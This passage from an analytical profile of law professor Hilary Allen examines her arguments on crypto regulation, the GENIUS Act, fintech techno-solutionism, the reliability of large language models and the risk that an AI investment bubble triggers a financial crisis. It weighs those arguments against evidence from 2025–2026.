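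In 2021 Allen mostly told Congress which kind of regulation to avoid. By 2023, after the failures of Terra, the crypto lender Celsius and FTX, she could point to losses. She told the House subcommittee that April that crypto's harms were "no longer hypothetical". Crypto funds hardly any real business, so one investor's profit has to come from another. She cited research by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, finding that most bitcoin investors in nearly every country studied had probably lost money. The licensing scheme in *Driverless Finance* requires a product to meet a real need, and by her account crypto as a whole does not.

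She also had trouble finding a milder form of regulation that she considered safe. Crypto was worth about $3 trillion at its peak, and its crash barely touched the wider economy. American subprime mortgages were worth about $1.3 trillion in March 2007, by one estimate, and helped cause a global crisis because banks were so exposed to them. Allen concluded that links to banks mattered more than size, and credited bank regulators with keeping banks and crypto apart. This was a little generous, since she herself mentioned the pressure on Silvergate, a bank that held deposits for FTX. Silvergate announced in March 2023 that it would close.

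Special rules for crypto could undo this separation. A federal license would make crypto look like a respectable investment to customers and a safe business to banks. If crypto then collapsed, the government would find it harder to refuse help.

Her other objection was that special rules would not stay confined to crypto. A crypto asset is a computer file whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain, and almost any share or bond could take that form. If the crypto rules were weaker, firms would have a reason to convert ordinary assets into crypto assets to qualify for them, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. In a *Financial Times* article, *Beware the Proposed US Crypto Regulation*, Allen (2022) called bills proposing such rules a possible Trojan horse and noted that FTX and other crypto firms had helped draft many of them.

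Senator Sherrod Brown, the committee's chairman, was open to a ban but said it would be "very difficult because it will go offshore", Fortune (2022) reported. Allen's argument that a ban could work relies on crypto being less decentralized than is claimed. The government could forbid the big exchanges to list tokens. For decentralized exchanges, it could go after the people who hold the voting tokens that control them, since the top 1% of addresses hold over 90% of the supply of some of these tokens. Some trading would survive, but she pointed out that other bans also reduce harm without ending the banned activity.

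If Congress would not go that far, she wanted a "Glass-Steagall 2.0", named after the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from Wall Street trading. It would keep banks out of crypto, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would apply its existing rules to the tokens. There would be fewer tokens, because issuers that had to publish audited accounts could no longer create them for nothing.

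Some economists who agreed with her about banks wanted even less regulation of crypto. Money and Banking's *Let Crypto Burn* (2022) quotes her testimony approvingly. Allen saw the appeal of leaving crypto alone to fail, but letters from Celsius customers had persuaded her that many had thought their money was safe.

### The case for clear rules

In *The Case for Regulating, Not Banning, Crypto*, Smith (2023) replied to the *Foreign Affairs* article on behalf of the Blockchain Association, an industry group. Schulp had already set out the case more fully at the FTX hearing. She argued that unclear American rules left known risks unaddressed and drove firms abroad. She wanted centralized exchanges to register with the SEC or the CFTC, depending on what they traded. Decentralized exchanges could register voluntarily, because rules for safeguarding customers' property make no sense for software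 that never holds it. Forcing such software to comply might bring back the middlemen it was meant to remove.

She also objected to the government deciding what crypto is worth. By some measures, about one in five Americans had already used it, some of them to send money to family abroad. She said that they were entitled to take the risk and that the prospect of some losing money did not justify harsh rules.

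Allen denied that confusion about U.S. rules had driven FTX abroad. FTX ran a separate U.S. exchange designed to comply with U.S. law, and did its riskier business elsewhere because the rules there were looser. Her proposal that Congress declare every crypto asset a security would also have made the rules clear. So the two witnesses disagreed more about how strict the rules should be than about how clear they should be.

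Allen's testimony may contain the best evidence for Schulp's side. Customers of FTX's Japanese exchange were due to get their assets back because, after the exchange Mt. Gox failed, Japan had required crypto exchanges to keep customers' assets separate. Allen cited this to show that firm rules work. But Japan had written those rules specifically for crypto exchanges, which suggests that special rules for crypto can be strict. Such rules would still not have resolved her worry about legitimacy, and Schulp's voluntary registration would be much looser than Japan's requirements.

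### Tokenization without crypto

Allen's testimony of June 2024 was friendlier to new technology. Tokenization means recording ownership of something like a bank deposit or a bond on a shared ledger that programs can act on. A buyer's money and a seller's bond could then change hands at the same instant, so neither side would risk paying and getting nothing. French Hill, the subcommittee's chairman, credited blockchains with much of the benefit, according to yyctrader, in *Congress Considers Benefits of Tokenizing Real World Assets*. Allen replied that a ledger with known, regulated operators could do the same things without a public blockchain's costs. (She admitted that this was no guarantee of success, since the Australian stock exchange had abandoned such a project.)

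She preferred tokenized bank deposits to stablecoins for payments on these ledgers. A bank can lend out most of its deposits, while a stablecoin issuer ties the money up in safe assets. Deposits are also insured.

Even so, faster settlement was not always better. Suppose one bank owes another $100 million and is owed $95 million in return. If they settle at the end of the day, only $5 million has to move. If every trade settles instantly, each bank needs the full amount it owes on hand. Round-the-clock transfers would also remove the pause that nights and weekends impose on a bank run. During the USDC panic, trading in the coin went on all weekend while banks were shut, but the closure gave officials two days to arrange a rescue.

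She used the hearing to attack FIT21, a crypto bill that the House had passed the month before. The bill would have removed certain assets from the SEC's jurisdiction if their issuers recorded them on a public blockchain. This closely resembled the loophole she had warned about in 2022.

### The GENIUS Act

President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first major federal law on stablecoins, on July 18, 2025. The Senate had passed it by 68 votes to 30 and the House by 308 to 122. The act lets bank subsidiaries and other companies with a federal or state license issue stablecoins. Issuers must hold at least a dollar of reserves for every dollar of coins, in cash, bank deposits, short-term Treasury debt and similar assets, and must report every month what those reserves contain. They may not pay interest to holders. If an issuer goes bankrupt, holders have first claim on the reserves.

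In *Hilary Allen foresees grave risks from recent US legislation deregulating stablecoins*, Allen objected that the act lets all kinds of companies, including the largest technology platforms, issue their own money. She thought it made crises more likely, raised the chance that the government would have to bail out a technology company, and added to Silicon Valley's political power. However, a listed company whose main business is not finance needs the unanimous approval of the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC.

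Supporters say the act's reserve and disclosure rules make stablecoins safer than they were without a federal law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent predicted that the act would strengthen the dollar's position abroad and increase demand for Treasury debt, since issuers would hold some of their reserves in it.

The reserve rules address the most basic danger, that an issuer has spent or gambled the money. They do not entirely prevent a repeat of March 2023, because issuers may still keep some reserves in bank deposits too large for federal insurance to cover. The act does not promise a rescue, but Allen fears that a stablecoin used by enough people would be rescued anyway, and good reserve rules may help one grow to that size.

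As of December 2026, no serious run has tested the act. It takes effect on January 18, 2027, or 120 days after regulators finish the main rules, whichever comes first. The day before Trump signed it, the House also passed the CLARITY Act, by 294 votes to 134, which would give the CFTC much of the responsibility for the rest of the crypto market. The Senate Agriculture Committee approved its own version in January 2026. In 2022, shortly before she joined the CFTC's advisory committee, Allen had opposed giving the agency such a role because it was much smaller than the SEC and had no legal duty to protect investors.

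## Fintech Dystopia and her views on AI, 2024–2026

Allen had argued in Congress against particular products and bills. In *Fintech and Techno-Solutionism*, a 2025 article in the Southern California Law Review, she argued that lawmakers kept finding such products attractive because of techno-solutionism, which means treating a complex social problem as a technical puzzle that a product can solve. The writer Evgeny Morozov popularized the idea in a 2013 book.

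Allen thinks that starting from a product rather than a problem often produces things that don't work, and that their promise reduces pressure for slower reforms that might. For example, the law professor Baradaran (2021) told Congress that many people without bank accounts had trouble receiving their pandemic stimulus checks, and that some had to pay fees to collect the money. Someone who starts from this problem might look at bank fees or low wages, while someone who starts from a stablecoin will ask how stablecoins could help, and may overlook that people without bank accounts usually can't get them.

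She then describes how this way of thinking weakens regulation. Regulators depend on companies to explain new technology and tend to admire successful ones, so they can come to see the world as the industry does without anyone bribing them. They become reluctant to regulate, which leaves room for regulatory arbitrage. A company may then try to make its advantage permanent through what the legal scholars Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry call "regulatory entrepreneurship", of which Uber is the best-known example. The company breaks or bends a rule, grows "too big to ban", and mobilizes its users to demand a law that permits what it already does.

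In finance, Allen traces the strategy back to PayPal. She told Ritholtz that customers kept money in PayPal wallets, and that this money looked very much like the deposits only banks may take. Several states investigated. Peter Thiel, a co-founder, lobbied Congress and the FDIC, and the company kept its business.

Allen proposes that regulators adopt "contextually informed skepticism", using what they know about past financial disasters to question what a new product is for and whom it might hurt. She says regulators can often just enforce existing laws. This skepticism is more an attitude than a procedure, and it is much vaguer than the licensing tests in *Driverless Finance*. Regulators also can't use it to determine which technologies are bad. Calling a product techno-solutionist is fair only after someone has shown that it fails to solve the problem, and the label adds little to that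 evidence.

Allen thinks finance is too dangerous for the lenient treatment that American authorities deliberately gave early internet companies, but she accepts that leniency may make sense where the possible harms are minor. She cites the legal scholar Anupam Chander, who credits that leniency with part of Silicon Valley's success.

### A free book for the beach

Allen doubted that much could be done quickly about techno-solutionism, but she thought that criticizing and even ridiculing it might weaken it somewhat. She tried to do so in *Fintech Dystopia: A Summer Beach Read about Silicon Valley Ruining Things*, releasing its nine chapters free online, one a week, from July 2025. The serial begins in Washington on December 14, 2022, the day she testified about FTX. In the introduction, she predicts that Silicon Valley will "cock things up worse than Wall Street ever did".

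In *Brave New World* (2025), a short piece announcing the serial *Fintech Dystopia*, Allen wrote that people who work on financial regulation rarely talk to those who study technology policy, and that she wanted to bring them together. New Books Network's *Hilary Allen, "Fintech Dystopia"* (2025) describes the serial as written for readers outside universities and government.

Its main claim about venture capital is that investors in fintech profit more from regulatory arbitrage than from better technology. Venture capital funds take money from pension funds and other investors, buy stakes in young companies, and sell the stakes a few years later. The managers typically charge 2% of the fund's assets each year and keep 20% of its profits. On a $1 billion fund, they would receive $20 million a year regardless of performance, plus $200 million if the fund makes a $1 billion profit. A fund usually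 lasts about ten years, and choosing and selling companies takes time, so each company has only five or six years to grow.

According to Allen, this leaves little room for technology that takes decades to develop and favors software that can expand quickly. One way to expand quickly is to avoid a rule that competitors have to follow. Allen told Ritholtz that some fintech lenders offer loans of about $400 until payday, with fees equivalent to hundreds of percent a year, but say they differ from payday lenders because they use AI to screen borrowers. The crypto company Coinbase acts as both broker and exchange, which securities law doesn't allow because of the conflicts of interest. By her account, after crypto prices crashed in 2022, Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm behind much of the industry, stopped investing in crypto startups for a time and spent heavily on lobbying.

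Ritholtz put the venture capitalists' defense to her. He said that most new companies fail and that even the best investors may make a hundred bets to find one that succeeds. He added that real innovation often falls between existing rules because the people who wrote them didn't anticipate it.

Allen replied mainly to his point about the rules. She said most fintech isn't very new. Fintech lending resembles payday lending, and crypto markets look like the unregulated stock markets of the 1920s, so she saw no reason why the old laws shouldn't apply. She agreed that society needs optimists who try things, but thought it had come to defer to them far too much.

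Her argument is persuasive about the products she names, but it doesn't really address the hundred bets. A high failure rate is compatible with her view, since the few winners might still owe their success to weak rules, but testing this would require comparing winners with losers across many funds. Allen instead has a collection of cases, and she noticed while writing that Andreessen Horowitz had backed almost all of them. Venture capital has also invested heavily in AI, where the technology has improved enormously, so her claim probably shouldn't be extended beyond fintech.

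At the end of the serial, Allen proposes that post offices offer basic banking and that people keep the ability to pay in cash. She would also strengthen competition, consumer protection and privacy law, ban crypto outright, and remove some of the public subsidies that benefit venture capital, which include favorable tax treatment.

Baradaran has argued for postal banking at more length, and considers a simple checking account at the post office the most effective way to reach people banks neglect. Zywicki (2019), in *Postal banking isn't the fix for financial inclusion*, objects that this is an old idea. American post offices offered small savings accounts from 1911 to 1966, and he thinks more competition and regulatory reform would now do more good. A postal account would spare people some fees, but it wouldn't help much if they borrow at high rates because they can't pay the rent. Allen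 made a similar point to Ritholtz, saying that the underlying problem was "economic precarity" and that people needed higher wages and Social Security benefits.

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, reviewed the serial very favorably that October in *You Have to Laugh at Fintech, Or You'll Cry* (Hartzog, 2026). He called it "the best kind of polemic" and praised its explanations of how blockchains work and why stablecoins do little for people without bank accounts. He had assigned it to his students and invited Allen to class, where he asked why she was so sharp with the industry. She said that it deserved every word. Hartzog was easy to win over, since Allen's 2025 article relies repeatedly on his Senate testimony about AI and closes with a line adapted from it. His review is good evidence that readers without a background in banking can understand the serial, but rather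 weak evidence that it would convince anyone in fintech.

### What she thinks of AI

Allen told Ritholtz in February 2026 that "AI" covers too many things to judge together. She described it as software that looks for patterns in data and acts on them, and did not object to many of its older uses. She called detecting fraudulent card payments "an A plus use" but declined to judge medical imaging.

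Allen criticized large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict and generate more. She said that because an LLM produces the statistically most likely next word, "there's no reasoning", and nobody can make it care about accuracy. Ritholtz assumed that the errors would become rarer, but Allen said they would not. She saw growing acceptance that the models had "hit a wall" and were "as accurate as they are going to get".

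From this she concluded that LLMs would save much less money than their makers promise. A company can dismiss its staff only if nobody has to check the software's work, and she thought leaving it unchecked was safe only where mistakes hardly matter. Even customer service can be riskier than it looks. An Air Canada chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight, which was against the airline's policy, and the airline was held responsible for the mistake.

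Allen also said that checking someone else's draft for errors is harder than writing it correctly oneself, which is why lawyers like to draft contracts themselves. She worried that junior lawyers who rely on LLMs from the start would never learn to catch errors, and that clients would then sue them for malpractice over the ones they missed. She therefore wants to keep LLMs out of legal education. Students can pick them up quickly later, as people did with Google.

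### How the claims have held up

The claim that LLMs had stopped improving has proved wrong. Nine months after the interview, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* (Epoch AI, November 2026) gives the previous record as 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and the new record was above that trend.

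Her claim about reasoning has held up little better. It describes the first stage of training fairly well, when a model learns to predict text. But developers then train models further on problems with checkable answers and reward the correct ones, so the most likely next word is no longer simply the one most common in human writing. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it says settles how quickly the number of steps needed to multiply two large matrices grows with their size. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, November 2026) describes the result. One could still refuse to call this reasoning, but then we can't infer much about what a model can do from its lack of reasoning.

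Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, assesses reliability by measuring how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. Among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, the firm counts the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) puts this share at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, from October, reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

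Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. A model with a 59% rate gives false answers to about 24 of the other 40, while one with a 4% rate gives about two. (Real models also differ in how many questions they get right.) So developers evidently can make a model decline to answer when it lacks the knowledge, whether or not it "cares", and Allen was wrong to rule this out. But not all developers have done so. Astra guessed the most of these four models while ranking second in the firm's overall index, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily guess less.

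Allen's worry about junior lawyers still holds even if AI models keep improving. It might even become more serious, because people find it hard to keep looking for errors they seldom find. But she offers no study of lawyers to support it, and a law firm could respond by having its juniors do some work without AI.

In her 2022 book, *Driverless Finance*, Allen worried about AI that trades too fast for people to stop, with many firms' programs acting in concert. That worry is compatible with her later criticism of AI as incompetent, because a bad tool can do more damage if everyone uses it. BotWay, her imaginary trading company, did not need intelligent software. Its program mistook correlations for causes, and people trusted it anyway. In her 2025 article, Allen repeats that AI is poor at predicting rare disasters and that wide reliance on it could make firms behave alike, citing the book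 for both points.

Her praise of fraud detection is also consistent with the book, although both concern older kinds of AI. Banks see fraud every day, so the software has plenty of examples to learn from, and a mistake may only block one customer's card. Financial crises are too rare to provide many examples, and a mistake involving one can affect everyone.

The two views conflict only if LLMs are so unreliable that firms give up on them, because then nobody would use them widely enough to cause a crisis. Allen avoids this conflict by assuming that managers will buy tools that don't work. She likes a remark by the writer Cory Doctorow, which she paraphrased for Ritholtz, that AI can't do your job but an AI salesman can convince your boss that it can. Now that the models have improved, she hardly needs that assumption. The failure of her 2026 claim about a ceiling makes her 2022 warning more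 relevant, because firms have better reasons to hand decisions to AI, and accurate programs that reach the same conclusion at the same moment could still all sell at once.

The February interview appears to be her latest detailed statement on LLMs, and she doesn't seem to have published a response to the models of late 2026. In September 2026, her author page at Just Security, a law and policy website, listed only one article, *How Congress Can Stop the Looming Crypto Disaster* (2025), which she and Steele wrote before the GENIUS Act became law.

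### The AI bubble

Allen's warning about an AI bubble is a separate argument, and someone who thinks highly of the technology could accept it. Railways, for example, changed the world but ruined many of their investors. Bloomberg Law's *AI Can Be Transformational and Still Be a Bubble* (2026) makes this distinction in its title.

In *Will the AI Bubble Trigger a Financial Crisis?*, published in October 2025, Allen thought that the AI bubble might be one of the share bubbles that end in a financial crisis, which tend to be those inflated with borrowed money. Most experts who expected a crash at the time thought it would resemble the one in 2000, when shares in internet companies collapsed and a recession followed, but the financial system kept working. Allen conceded that history gave this view some support, since many share bubbles since the Second World War had ended without a financial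 crisis.

Her chain starts with a few large technology companies whose share prices depend on their plans for AI. Hedge funds own many of these shares and have borrowed heavily. Suppose a fund has $20 of its own money and $80 of loans, and puts $50 into technology shares and $50 into other assets. If the technology shares fall by 30%, the fund loses $15, leaving it with $85 of assets and only $5 of its own money. Like the imaginary HAL Bank, it has to sell assets to repay its lenders. To bring its own money back to 20% of its assets, it must sell $60 worth. It has only $35 of technology shares left, so at least $25 must come from its other assets. A fall in technology shares can therefore spread to markets that have nothing to do with AI.

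If the technology shares fall by more than 40%, the fund loses all its own money and its lenders start to lose theirs. The numbers in this example are not Allen's. She cited an estimate that hedge funds had borrowed a record $6.2 trillion. Banks had lent $1.7 trillion, or 13% of their loans, to non-bank financial firms, including hedge funds and the brokers that lend to them.

She added two indirect ways that trouble could reach the banks. Banks lend to private credit funds, which make loans outside the banking system, and these funds lend to the builders of data centers. If the builders default, the banks could lose money too. Crypto prices also tend to move with share prices, so a stock market crash could start a run on stablecoins that spreads to banks and the market for Treasury debt.

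Spending on AI has grown a great deal since she wrote. Quinn Emanuel's *Client Alert* (2026) puts AI revenue in 2025 at roughly $60 billion and capital spending at roughly $400 billion. According to *After the AI Crash* (2026), Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle expected to spend about $700 billion in 2026.

Revenue has grown as well, much faster than one would expect if LLMs were as useless as Allen suggested. Fortune reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. At that rate, one company would take in more in a year than Quinn Emanuel's figure for all AI revenue in 2025. But Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, and its quarterly growth had slowed to about 47%. It had also committed to spending about $895 billion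 in future years, roughly 13 times its annual revenue at the current rate, so it will need to keep growing quickly for years to pay for this.

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, had net income of $65.3 billion in a single quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). This profit is weaker evidence against a bubble than it looks, because Nvidia's sales come largely from other companies' spending on data centers and would fall if those companies cut back.

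Who would bear the losses matters most to Allen's argument. A January 2026 letter to Treasury Secretary Bessent, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, cites estimates that AI and technology companies will spend nearly $3 trillion on data centers by 2028 but can cover only $1.4 trillion themselves. Bonds would supply $200 billion of the rest, and the companies were turning to private credit, private equity and securitization for much of the remainder. Quinn Emanuel adds that in under two years they had moved more than $120 billion of data center spending off their balance sheets. Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* warns that much of this financing is hard for outsiders to see. The FCIC found that lenders in 2008 had the same difficulty judging one another.

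So the private credit route looks more worrying than when she described it. The hedge fund route is harder to update because her figures on hedge funds' borrowing are from 2025. The companies are still paying for nearly half of the construction with their own cash. If that money is wasted, shareholders will take the loss, much as they did in 2000.

Bernstein, Kovvali and Zhang (2026), in *Economic Bubbles Can Be Constructive*, are more optimistic. They argue that some bubbles help long-term growth, and that governments and financial institutions can limit the damage from destructive ones. In November 2026, Jared Bernstein told the economist Paul Krugman that AI was probably a bubble, citing more than $1 trillion of capital spending (Raw Story, *'Terrifies me'*, 2026). Allen would agree that regulation could contain a crash, but she complains that American regulators were instead allowing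 more borrowing and closer links between banks and crypto.

The government could also contain a crash by rescuing companies. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, Sherer urges policymakers to prepare now to refuse bailouts. Refusing would be fairly easy if only shareholders were losing money, but much harder if banks were in danger.

Allen's 2025 article ends with the caveat that the financial system "may well weather" the end of the bubble, especially if the bubble deflates slowly. By February 2026 she sounded more certain, telling Ritholtz that "we're on the brink of a crisis", though she refused to say when it would come. No crisis had come as of early December 2026. The article is more useful than the interview because a warning without a date is almost impossible to disprove, while the article names things regulators can measure, such as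 how much hedge funds borrow and how much banks lend to them.
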